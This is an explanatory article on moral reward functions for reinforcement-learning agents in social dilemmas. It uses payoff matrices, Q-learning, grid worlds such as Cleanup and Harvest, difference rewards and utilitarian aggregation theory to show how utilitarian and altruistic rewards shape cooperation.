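# Utilitarian, altruistic and fairness-based reward functions for reinforcement-learning agents in social dilemmas

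## Social dilemmas, learning agents and moral rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it more reward. When several agents share an environment, each one's reward usually depends on what the others do. Some of these situations are social dilemmas, games in which each player is tempted to act in a way that leaves the group worse off than mutual cooperation would. For example, each boat in a shared fishery gains by taking more fish, but the stock collapses if they all do. Agents that learn only from their own payoffs often fail to cooperate in these games.

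One remedy is to change the reward an agent learns from. A designer can use a utilitarian reward, which is the sum of everybody's payoffs; an altruistic reward, which mixes the agent's own payoff with another agent's; or a fairness-based reward, which rises as payoffs become more equal. Each expresses a moral preference as a formula. Understanding how these rewards work requires a few example games, a little game theory and a rough idea of how the agents learn.

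### Three small games

The smallest social dilemmas have two players, who each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry gives the usual names for the four payoffs that describe such a game. If both players cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff.

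Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, count a game as a social dilemma when it meets four conditions:

1. R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S: cooperating together beats cooperating alone.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R (greed) or P > S (fear), or both.

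Greed is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and fear is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* notes that these words describe differences between payoffs and imply no emotion.

The matrices below come from *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023). The Prisoner's Dilemma in the first row is the running example.

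| Game | T | R | P | S | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma (or Chicken) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, greed and fear both push players towards defection. In the Volunteer's Dilemma only greed does, because each player would like the other to do the unpleasant job, but if nobody does it, both get the worst payoff in the game. In the Stag Hunt the only motive to defect is fear. Two hunters together can catch a stag, the best result for both, but a hunter who doubts the other's commitment goes after a hare instead.

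### Best responses and equilibria

A best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. In the running example, a player facing a cooperator gets 4 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, while a player facing a defector gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. Defection is therefore a dominant action, meaning a best response to anything the other player might do. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by switching alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium in this game, and it gives each player 2, although mutual cooperation would give each of them 3.

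Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) note in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* that the other two games, the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, have no dominant action and two equilibria each in which players do not randomise. In the Volunteer's Dilemma the best response is to do the opposite of the other player, so one volunteers and the other free-rides. In the Stag Hunt the best response is to do the same as the other player, so either both cooperate or both defect. It is therefore harder to produce cooperation with a moral reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma than in the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium and the agents only have to reach it.

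Repetition changes the picture. Players who meet again and again can make today's move depend on yesterday's, and the prospect of future defection can then hold cooperation in place (game theorists call the general result the folk theorem). Usui and Ueda (2021), in *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma*, worked out which strategies are stable when two learners remember one round and take turns adapting to each other. Of the sixteen deterministic strategies, three can be stable over a range of conditions:

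- Always defect, which is stable under all conditions.
- Grim, which cooperates only after a round in which both players cooperated. It is stable if the discount factor γ, the weight of a reward one round later relative to a reward now, exceeds (T − R)/(T − P). In the running example that is 1/2.
- Win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates after rounds in which both players made the same move and defects after the others. It needs γ above (T − R)/(R − P). In the running example that is 1, and γ has to be below 1, so the strategy is never stable there.

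Moderately patient selfish players could therefore sustain cooperation in the running example by playing Grim, but this does not establish whether a learning algorithm would arrive at that strategy.

### How the agents learn, and why selfish ones tend to defect

Q-learning, the simplest of the algorithms that matter here, keeps a table of numbers. The entry Q(s, a) estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. For Tennant and colleagues the state is the pair of moves from the previous round, which makes four states, two actions and eight entries. After every round the agent corrects one entry:

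$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\Big[\,r + \gamma \max_{b} Q_{\text{old}}(s',b)\Big]$$

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s' is the state that follows, and b stands for any action the agent could take there. The bracket is what the agent now has reason to expect, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves towards it. Tennant and colleagues used α = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 and started all entries at zero. If both agents defect in the first round, each receives 2, and each agent's entry for defecting in that state rises from 0 to 0.02. The agents chose at random at first and relied increasingly on the table over 10,000 rounds.

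Random play at the start favours defection. Against an opponent who cooperates half the time, defecting earns (4 + 2)/2 = 3 on average and cooperating earns (3 + 1)/2 = 2. The opponent's next move does not depend on this one, so no later reward makes up the difference, and both agents' tables come to favour defection. As the randomness fades, each agent faces a defector, and defecting is still the best response. In *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) confirm that when an agent plays against a copy of itself and the moves are purely random, always defecting is the only policy on which the learning rule can settle. The selfish agents of Tennant and colleagues learned to defect against every opponent, even though their discount factor was far above the threshold for Grim.

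Learning independently makes things worse because each agent treats the other as part of the environment, as Leibo and colleagues put it. It does not account for how its own defections train the other agent to defect.

This tendency has exceptions. Bertrand and colleagues proved that Q-learners with sufficiently optimistic starting values leave mutual defection and learn win-stay, lose-shift, though only for payoffs that make this strategy stable. The payoffs in the running example do not. In the simulations of *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), Q-learners with no memory drifted in and out of cooperation when the payoff for cooperating was high enough. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that when two Q-learners play each other, short-sighted or forgetful ones defect and others cooperate to varying degrees.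 An agent's training partners also matter. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) reports that an isolated pair of selfish learners slides into mutual defection, while a population whose members learn at different speeds can escape it. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) got self-interested sequence models to cooperate by training them with a diverse set of co-players. Because all of these agents learned only from their own payoffs, attributing cooperation to a moral reward requires a selfish baseline with the same algorithm, payoffs and starting values.

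A table is no use when the state is a picture of a map with five agents on it. Leibo and colleagues replaced it with a neural network that estimates the Q-values. Much of the later grid-world work uses policy gradients, in which the network directly outputs π(a|s), the probability of each action in each state. After an action the algorithm estimates its advantage A, which is how much better the discounted rewards turned out than the network had predicted for that state. It then shifts the network's weights θ in the direction

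$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t;\theta)\,A(s_t,a_t)$$

so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely. For a selfish agent the advantage counts only the agent's own rewards, so the trouble with social dilemmas remains.

### From game payoff to moral reward

A moral preference enters this machinery at a single point, the reward term in the update. The environment computes game payoffs from the players' actions as before. A reward function takes the payoffs of both players and returns one number, the moral reward, and the agent learns from that. Tennant and colleagues call the game payoff the extrinsic reward and the moral reward the intrinsic one. If the moral reward depends only on the current payoffs, one can write it into the cells of the matrix and look for dominant actions and equilibria in this transformed game. (Some of their moral rewards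 depend on moves instead. One of them penalises an agent for defecting on somebody who cooperated in the previous round.)

Take an agent that values only the other player's payoff. Its side of the running example changes as follows, with the game payoff on the left of each arrow and the moral reward on the right:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 |
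| Agent defects | 4 → 1 | 2 → 2 |

Cooperation is now dominant because it yields 3 instead of 1 against a cooperator and 4 instead of 2 against a defector. This can go wrong because the agent receives its highest moral reward when the other player exploits it (top right cell).

The idea comes from interdependence theory in social psychology, which the chapter *Interdependence theory* traces to work by Thibaut and Kelley in 1959 and a fuller statement by Kelley and Thibaut in 1978. The theory holds that people transform the "given matrix" of a situation before they act. They apply an "outcome transformation" that reflects how they feel about different distributions, and then act on the resulting "effective matrix". In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) connected these terms to extrinsic and intrinsic reward. *A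 game theoretic framework for incentive-based models of intrinsic motivation* had already studied artificial agents in transformed games, including a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1.

Each player has its own effective matrix, so when a moral agent meets a selfish one, only the moral agent's matrix changes, and defection remains the selfish agent's dominant action. The moral agent also needs to know what the other agent earned. A simulation can easily provide this information, but Hughes and colleagues point out that elsewhere the group's rewards may be unavailable, for instance because of privacy.

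### Dilemmas that unfold over time

Leibo and colleagues argued that cooperation in real dilemmas is a way of behaving over time that an agent has to learn to carry out, rather than a single move as in a matrix game. They introduced sequential social dilemmas to capture this. To test whether a game is one, they collect cooperative and selfish policies, play them against each other, and enter the average returns in a two-by-two matrix. The game is a sequential social dilemma if that matrix satisfies the four conditions above.

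They built two such games. In Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes a rival after two hits. In Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey and earn more if both are nearby when it is caught. Both games produced matrices of the Prisoner's Dilemma type, but the agents learned differently in them. Larger neural networks led to more defection in Gathering, where the hard skill is aiming at a rival, and to less defection in Wolfpack, where the hard skill is hunting together. More patient agents defected more in both games, the opposite of what the threshold for Grim would suggest. In Gathering, the likely reason is that the benefit of removing a rival comes only later, when there are more apples to take. A payoff matrix, whether transformed or not, therefore does not determine what agents will learn.

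Two grid worlds from Hughes and colleagues have become standard. In both, five agents move around a map, and each sees only a 15-by-15-cell window. Each apple gives a reward of 1. Any agent can fine another, which lowers its own reward by 1 and the target's by 50.

Cleanup is a public-good problem. Apples grow in an orchard, and their growth slows as waste builds up in a separate body of water. New waste appears with probability 0.5 at each step until it covers 40% of the water, at which point no apples grow at all. Every episode starts just past that point, so nobody eats until somebody leaves the orchard to clean. Cleaning earns nothing and takes time. (Rules vary: in the version used by *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) it also costs 1 per use.)

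Harvest is a commons, a shared resource that the group can exhaust. An apple regrows with probability 0.05 per step if at least three others remain within two cells, 0.02 if two remain, 0.005 if one remains, and 0 if none remain. An agent cooperates here by leaving apples unpicked.

With more than two players, a Schelling diagram replaces the matrix. It plots what one agent earns by cooperating and by defecting against the number of other agents who cooperate. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew these diagrams for *SocialJax*, a fast reimplementation of these and other environments, and found greed in their version of Cleanup. Apples grow only if at least three agents clean, and once enough do, another agent earns more by picking apples. In the open version of Harvest they found fear. One defector who takes the last apple of each patch hurts everyone, but an agent surrounded by cooperators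 does best by cooperating. Cleanup is therefore closer to the Volunteer's Dilemma, and open Harvest to the Stag Hunt. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) applies the same check to language-model agents whose prompts assign them a selfish or a group-minded role.

Selfish agents do badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, they had a return of 0 in Cleanup and 67 in open Harvest, while agents that shared a common reward reached 970 and 420. In experiments by McKee and colleagues, selfish agents learned to stop fining each other but did not improve further.

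### Measuring the outcome

No single number describes how a group has fared, so researchers report several. Collective return adds up the game payoffs of all agents. Minimum return is the payoff of whoever got least. Equality measures usually derive from the Gini coefficient. For N agents with episode returns R^i, Hughes and colleagues use

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N \sum_i R^i}$$

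Tennant and colleagues instead compute one minus the absolute payoff difference divided by the payoff sum in every round, and add up the results. Their version of minimum return likewise adds up the lower payoff of each round. One round of the running example scores as follows on their measures:

| Outcome | Total | Equality | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Both defect | 4 | 1 | 2 |
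| One exploits the other | 5 | 0.4 | 1 |

Equality alone does not distinguish the best outcome from mutual defection, and ranking by the total alone puts exploitation above mutual defection. The two equality formulas also give different scores, so results from different papers are not directly comparable. When the same agent exploits the other throughout an episode, the formula used by Hughes and colleagues gives 0.7, while the table shows 0.4.

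Two of these measures have the same formula as a moral reward. Summed over an episode, the utilitarian reward of Tennant and colleagues is the collective return, and their equality reward is their equality measure. But rewards and outcome measures have different uses. An agent's algorithm receives a reward at each step, which affects the outcome only through what that agent learns and the actions it controls. The experimenter calculates an outcome measure afterwards from all the agents' game payoffs, regardless of which rewards they learned from. Outcome measures also provide a common scale, unlike moral rewards. In the running example, a utilitarian reward can reach 6, while an equality reward never exceeds 1. Rewarding a quantity also does not guarantee more of it. In the 2023 experiments, agents with the equality reward produced less equality than those with the other moral rewards, because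 on some runs they had not finished learning.

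## Maximising the total payoff

The most direct way to make an agent work for the group is to train it on the group's total payoff. For an agent M and an opponent O, Tennant and colleagues define the utilitarian reward as the sum of the two game payoffs in that round, r_M + r_O. With n agents it becomes

$$U_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} r_j$$

Every agent then receives the same reward, so research on cooperative agents calls it a team reward, common reward or shared reward. Some implementations divide the sum by the number of agents, n. If n is fixed, this scales the rewards down without changing which actions earn more.

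In the running example, the utilitarian reward changes an agent's side of the matrix as follows:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 → 6 | 1 → 5 |
| Agent defects | 4 → 5 | 2 → 4 |

Cooperation is now dominant, because it earns a reward of 6 instead of 5 against a cooperator and 5 instead of 4 against a defector. Whatever the other agent does, cooperating lowers the agent's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, so it adds 1 to the total. Against an opponent who moves at random, cooperating earns 5.5 on average and defecting 4.5, so random play early in training no longer favours defection. But a utilitarian agent keeps cooperating with a defector, so a selfish opponent can exploit it.

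The utilitarian reward makes cooperation dominant if 2R > T + S and T + S > 2P. Only the first inequality is part of the definition of a social dilemma. Both hold in the Volunteer's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt with the payoffs given earlier. If P in that Stag Hunt rises from 2 to 3, the second inequality fails, because two hare hunters then get 6 between them, while a stag hunter and a hare hunter get 5. Mutual cooperation still gives the highest total, 10, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so two utilitarian agents that start out defecting may keep defecting.

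### When exploitation gives the highest total

Now take a game with T = 7, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The payoffs have the same order as in any Prisoner's Dilemma, and selfish players defect. But T + S is 7 and 2R is only 6, so the game violates the third condition for a social dilemma, and the totals look like this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 6 | 7 |
| Agent defects | 7 | 2 |

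The best response is now to do the opposite of the other agent. The game has two pure-strategy equilibria, and in each, one agent gets a game payoff of 7 and the other gets 0. The exploited agent has no incentive to defect, because that would lower its moral reward from 7 to 2.

If the agents took turns exploiting each other, each would average 3.5 per round, which is more than the 3 from steady cooperation. But the total is 7 per round whether they take turns or one always exploits the other, so the utilitarian reward gives them no incentive to take turns. In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) object to maximising the total for a similar reason and use proportional fairness instead. Their example is a healthy person who, on a strict utilitarian calculation, ought to give a kidney to a stranger.

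The same thing happens in sequential games where some agents must give up reward so that others can gain. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained agents in Escape Room, where a door opens only if enough agents pull a lever at the same time. With five agents, three have to pull the lever and lose 1 each, while the two at the door get 10 each, so the best possible total is 17. In every group that learned to escape, the same agents pulled the lever in every episode.

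In one set of Cleanup experiments, the most productive agents used a reward similar to the utilitarian one. Each agent's reward was its own payoff plus the average outcome of the other agents. A group of five collected 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. With a fairness-based reward, all five agents shared the apples and the cleaning about equally, but their total was about 12% lower.

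### What adding payoffs assumes

A sum of payoffs is only meaningful if one unit for one agent is worth as much as one unit for another. The agents' payoff scales do not need the same zero point. If one agent received a fixed bonus of 100 in every cell of the matrix, every total would rise by 100 and the same actions would still give the highest total.

The best-known argument for adding comes from economics, in Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His aggregation theorem concerns a group of individuals and an impartial observer who ranks outcomes on behalf of the group. It has two assumptions:

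1. The individuals and the observer all have preferences over gambles that obey the axioms of expected utility theory. One of these is independence, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains as follows: if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both does not change which is better.
2. If every individual is indifferent between two prospects, so is the observer.

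It follows that the observer's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities u_i, with weights c_i and a constant b:

$$U = \sum_i c_i u_i + b$$

The proof uses the second assumption to show that the observer's utility depends only on the individuals' utilities. The first assumption implies that the utility of a gamble, for each individual and for the observer, is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The only functions of the individuals' utilities that satisfy this for all gambles are weighted sums plus a constant.

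So the theorem supports adding utilities but does not determine their weights. The essay *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* points out that some people's utilities could count for more than others'. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that a rational person with an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place would value a situation at the average of everyone's utilities.

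Giving everyone equal weight is meaningful only once their utilities are measured in a common unit. A person's preferences over gambles determine their utility scale except for its zero point and unit, which are arbitrary, as they are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten represents the same preferences but gives that person ten times the influence on an unweighted sum. It is also disputed whether a scale built from choices between gambles measures well-being at all.

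Some economists have concluded that there is no right way to fix the units. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry, Kenneth Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Amartya Sen replied that a planner who ranks outcomes for a society may need information beyond individual preferences, including comparable measurements of welfare. Yew-Kwang Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* also defends comparisons. Ng argues that the smallest increase in happiness a person can notice, an idea he takes from the economist Francis Edgeworth, could serve as a common unit.

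With artificial agents, the designer writes down the numbers and thereby decides the matter, perhaps without noticing. Suppose that agent A's payoffs in the running example are multiplied by ten and agent B's stay the same. The totals become:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 30 + 3 = 33 | 10 + 4 = 14 |
| A defects | 40 + 1 = 41 | 20 + 2 = 22 |

With the utilitarian reward, defection is now dominant for A and cooperation is dominant for B, so A ends up exploiting B. Any factor above two would have this effect, because A gives up one of its own units by cooperating and B gains two. The change would not affect a selfish agent's behaviour, because in Q-learning with a table that starts at zero, every entry would become ten times as large and the best action in each state would stay the same.

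*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) uses a game called Checkers, in which one agent scores 10 for the team with each apple and loses 10 with each lemon, while the other scores 1 and loses 1. The team scores highest when the second agent eats the lemons that block the way and leaves the apples to the first.

Learned behaviour does not always follow this logic, though. Mohamed and colleagues doubled the value of an apple for two of five agents in Cleanup. Leaving more apples to these two would have raised the total, but under every reward tested the two ate about as many apples as the others. A designer can also rescale the payoffs beforehand, for example so that every agent's best outcome counts as 1 and its worst as 0. That restores the original solution in the example above, but rescaling is itself a judgement about how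 much each agent's gains matter.

### Reward for other agents' work

When all agents learn from the total, each receives reward for events it did not cause. In Cleanup, an idle agent gets +1 whenever one of the four others eats an apple, and the learning algorithm then makes idling a little more likely. These errors eventually average out, but more slowly in larger groups. If the other agents' payoffs vary independently, each with variance σ², they add (n − 1)σ² of noise to the reward, while the effect of the agent's own action stays the same size. The number of trials needed to detect that effect therefore grows roughly in proportion to group size.

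A study of drone teams, *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026), found that as the number of agents grew, a shared reward gave a less clear signal of each agent's contribution, and individual rewards worked better. Part of the problem is that summing rewards loses information. *Explicit Credit Assignment through Local Rewards and Dependence Graphs* (2026) notes that individual rewards cannot be recovered from their total.

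Sunehag and colleagues described a related failure, the "lazy agent" problem, in which one agent does the work and another learns to do nothing. For example, two footballers might learn from the number of goals their team scores. Once one becomes the better shot, the other's attempts lower the team's score on average, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never improves. The weaker player is maximising the team's reward as well as their present skill allows, so they are not free-riding in the usual sense.

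Their remedy, the value-decomposition network, splits the team's Q-value into one part per agent:

$$Q(h^1,\dots,h^n,a^1,\dots,a^n) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde{Q}_i(h^i,a^i)$$

Here h^i is what agent i has observed and done so far, and a^i is its action. Training adjusts all the parts together so that their sum predicts the team's reward. After training, each agent picks the action for which its own part is highest. In seven two-player tasks, this worked much better than independent learning from the team reward, and better than one central learner controlling both agents. Laziness still occurred in a hard task with a single narrow corridor, until the agents also shared the weights of their networks.

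Those tasks were purely cooperative, and value decomposition has done less well in social dilemmas. In the SocialJax version of Cleanup, Guo and colleagues found that selfish agents cleaned 9 river tiles, agents with value decomposition cleaned about 14, and agents that learned independently from the total payoff cleaned 110. Value decomposition beat selfish learning in several other games, though, including all three versions of Harvest. Guo and colleagues attribute its weakness in harder dilemmas to the simple sum it uses, which cannot represent complicated interactions between agents. Agents trained with another remedy, a central value estimate that draws on all agents' observations during training, cleaned 134 tiles in Cleanup but did worse than independent learners from the total in two other games.

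In the same experiments, training on the total did not always produce the highest total. In Cleanup, the return rose from 970 to 1,780 when each agent counted the others' payoffs only half as much as its own, although results varied widely between runs. The improvement may be because an agent learns more easily from a reward more closely tied to its own actions. In open Harvest and in a gift-giving game, however, training on the full total gave the best results. Leaving out the group's payoff can also hurt results. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports that methods relying heavily on individual rewards failed in a four-agent version of Cleanup.

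Hughes and colleagues also object that agents trained on the total payoff overfit to their co-players. An agent that has trained only with teammates who clean the river may be of little use in a group where nobody does.

### Difference rewards

A difference reward keeps the utilitarian goal but removes the part of the total for which the agent is not responsible. It is the total minus what the total would have been if the agent had done something else, usually nothing:

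$$D_i = G(a_i, a_{-i}) - G(d_i, a_{-i})$$

G is the group's total, a_i the agent's action, a_{-i} the actions of the others, and d_i a default action. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) traces the idea to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 1999. The second term does not depend on the agent's actual action, so subtracting it cannot change which of the agent's actions is best.

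The Prisoner's Dilemma has no action for doing nothing, so let the default be defection. The running example then gives:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 6 − 5 = 1 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Agent defects | 5 − 5 = 0 | 4 − 4 = 0 |

The agent gets 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting, and the other agent's move no longer affects its reward. With the plain total, the other agent's move affected the reward as much as the agent's own. The choice of default matters, however, because if the default were that the game did not take place and nobody received anything, the difference reward would equal the total and remove no noise.

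Difference rewards improve the learning signal without changing the objective, so in the game with T = 7, an agent still does better by defecting on a cooperator, which earns it 0, than by cooperating, which earns it 6 − 7 = −1. They also do not divide the total among the agents. In the running example, two cooperators get 1 each, although they earned 6 together. In a three-agent example from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), the difference rewards of 6, 6 and 3 add up to more than the team produced, because they count gains from working together more than once. Shapley values, which average each agent's contribution over all the orders in which the group could have formed, do add up to the total. However, computing them takes 2^(n−1) comparisons per agent instead of one, or 512 per agent in a group of ten.

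Recent experiments support difference rewards in cooperative tasks. Moghaddasi trained eight simulated firefighting units to contain a spreading fire. After each step, the simulator replayed the step with the same random events but without one unit's water or firebreak. That unit's reward was the amount of burning it had prevented. The burn score (lower is better) was 20.9% with difference rewards and 26.6% with a single shared reward, and difference rewards did better in all eight pairs of runs. Estimating each unit's credit with a neural network instead of replays did no better than the shared reward. The networks predicted the team's return well but overestimated the credit for single actions by a factor of 9 to 42. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) also reports gains from difference rewards in teams of language models, on its stricter measures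 and with modest added computation.

These results do not carry straight over to sequential social dilemmas. Fighting a fire reduces the burning at once, but cleaning a river brings benefits much later and mostly to others. In Cleanup, a difference reward could cover a single time step, with standing still as the default. An agent that eats an apple would then get 1, because the total for that step would have been 1 lower if it had stood still. An agent that cleans would get 0, because cleaning changes nobody's payoff in that step. When the new apples appear, the agents that eat them get the credit. Apart from fines and races for the same apple, this reward is the same as the selfish one, so the dilemma remains.

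To credit the cleaner, the designer would have to replay the rest of the episode without the cleaning and compare the returns. Such comparisons are noisy. Moghaddasi used replays to the end of the episode to check the neural networks' estimates, and even 256 replays per action were too few to tell which of a unit's actions were better. Adding a potential takes less computation. The designer assigns a score to each state and rewards agents for moving to states with higher scores, such as those with a cleaner river. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), combining potentials with difference rewards can speed up learning without changing the Nash equilibria.

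### What the agent must be able to observe

The training system needs the other agents' payoffs to compute a utilitarian reward, but the trained agent's policy needs only its own observations. Those observations still affect how well the agent learns. In Cleanup, for example, when a teammate eats an apple outside the agent's field of view, the agent receives a reward with no visible cause.

A difference reward also requires the total payoff in a situation that never occurred. In a matrix game, the payoff matrix and the other agent's move are enough to calculate it. Other environments require a simulator that can return to an earlier state, a known formula for the total, or a learned estimate of it. Sunehag and colleagues considered difference rewards impractical for this reason, and *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) also argues that they scale poorly and need privileged information.

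If the other agents' payoffs are hidden, an agent can estimate them. Mohamed and colleagues had each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it during training to what the others observed and did. For example, an agent could use its own reward for an apple to estimate another agent's. In Cleanup, groups using such estimates produced about as much as groups that received the true payoffs, but in Harvest they produced less. The method assumes that all agents value the same things equally. If they do not, the agent adds up what it would have received in the others' place, and so compares payoffs between agents on its own scale.

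## Giving weight to other agents' payoffs

The utilitarian reward counts every other agent's payoff as much as the agent's own. An altruistic reward makes this weight adjustable. For agent i and another agent j, it is

$$A_i = r_i + w\,r_j$$

The altruism weight w is the value an agent places on one unit of the other's payoff relative to one unit of its own. An agent is selfish at w = 0 and utilitarian at w = 1. Above 1, it values the other's payoff more than its own. As w grows without bound, the agent approaches pure altruism, where the reward is r_j alone.

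Weights can also be negative. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses −1 for an agent that values harm to others as much as its own welfare.

In larger groups of n agents, the designer can add w times the sum of the others' payoffs or w times their average. With the average, each other agent's payoff has weight w/(n − 1), which is w/4 in a group of five, compared with w in a pair.

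### The weight at which cooperation pays

Suppose the other agent cooperates. Cooperating then earns a moral reward of R + wR and defecting earns T + wS, so cooperating is better if

$$w > \frac{T-R}{R-S}$$

If the other agent defects, cooperating earns S + wT and defecting earns P + wP, so cooperating is better if

$$w > \frac{P-S}{T-P}$$

The numerators are greed and fear, which are what cooperation costs the agent. The denominators are what the other agent gains from it. In the running example, cooperating always costs 1 and gives the other agent 2, so both thresholds are 1/2. At exactly 1/2 the agent is indifferent, because both actions earn 4.5 against a cooperator and 3 against a defector. The three example games compare as follows:

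| Game | Threshold against a cooperator | Threshold against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 1/2 | −1/4 |
| Stag Hunt | −1/4 | 1/2 |

Where the threshold is negative, even a selfish agent cooperates. Any weight above 1/2 makes cooperation dominant in all three games.

The thresholds do not show how easily an agent will learn to cooperate. In the running example, cooperating earns 2w − 1 more than defecting, whatever the other agent does. This advantage is 1 for a utilitarian agent but only 0.2 for an agent with w = 0.6, and noisy estimates can easily hide a difference that small.

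In larger groups, the threshold can depend heavily on what the others are doing. In a five-agent version of Escape Room, for example, three agents have to pull the lever to open the door. If two are already pulling, a third can open the door by joining them. It loses 1 and the others gain 20 in total, so any weight above 1/20 on the sum of the others' payoffs is enough to make it pull. If nobody else is pulling, no weight is enough, because one agent can't open the door alone.

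A weight that works in some training runs can also fail in others. In one of Mohamed and colleagues' Escape Room experiments, the agents estimated each other's payoffs, and a fairly low weight on those payoffs was enough in trial runs. In the final runs, the groups reached only about half the best possible total, because pulling the lever still counted as a loss at that weight.

### When helping costs more than it gives

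Utilitarian and purely altruistic agents both cooperate in the running example, but they act differently when helping lowers the total payoff. Suppose each of two agents can help the other, which lowers the helper's payoff by 3 and raises the other's by 1. The threshold is now w = 3. A utilitarian agent doesn't help, because helping would lower the total by 2. A pure altruist helps, because its reward counts only the other agent's gain of 1.

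Two pure altruists therefore both help, and each gets a game payoff of 1 − 3 = −2. If neither had helped, each would have got 0. The moral reward has created a social dilemma in a game that had none, because helping is dominant for both agents, yet each would get a higher moral reward if both refrained (0 instead of −2).

McKee and colleagues quote a similar observation from Kelley and Thibaut's work on interdependence theory. In many games, if one person transforms their payoffs prosocially, the other does better by acting on their own original payoffs than by making a similar transformation.

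Keeping w at 1 or below prevents this waste. An agent with such a weight gives up some of its own payoff only if the other agent gains more than that amount, so any sacrifice raises the total. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) restricted its experiments to weights of 0 and 1 for this reason.

### One altruist in a Stag Hunt

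In the running example, a selfish partner can exploit an altruistic agent as easily as it can exploit a utilitarian one. However, Peysakhovich and Lerer showed that altruism can benefit the altruist itself in a Stag Hunt.

Their argument concerns what agents expect of each other. Suppose an agent believes that its partner will hunt the stag with probability p, picks the action with the higher expected reward, and raises or lowers p after seeing what the partner did. With the Stag Hunt payoffs used here (T = 4, R = 5, P = 2, S = 1), the agent hunts if

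$$p > \frac{1-2w}{2+2w}$$

A selfish agent needs p above 1/2 to hunt. With w = 1/4 it needs p above only 1/5, and with w above 1/2 it hunts regardless of p. If two selfish agents both start with p = 0.4, both go after hares, and each takes the other's choice as further evidence that the other won't hunt. If one of them instead has w = 1, it hunts from the start. Its partner then raises p and starts hunting too once p passes 1/2. The altruist's game payoff is 1 until its partner joins and 5 afterwards, compared with 2 if both had kept going after hares.

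Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in two-player Stag Hunts, making either player more altruistic enlarges the set of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting. In simulations with policy-gradient learners, giving one agent w = 1 worked almost as well as giving it to both.

Results in larger groups depended on who was connected to whom. With five agents in a star-shaped network, making only the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would hunt. When all five were connected to each other, a single prosocial agent had little influence.

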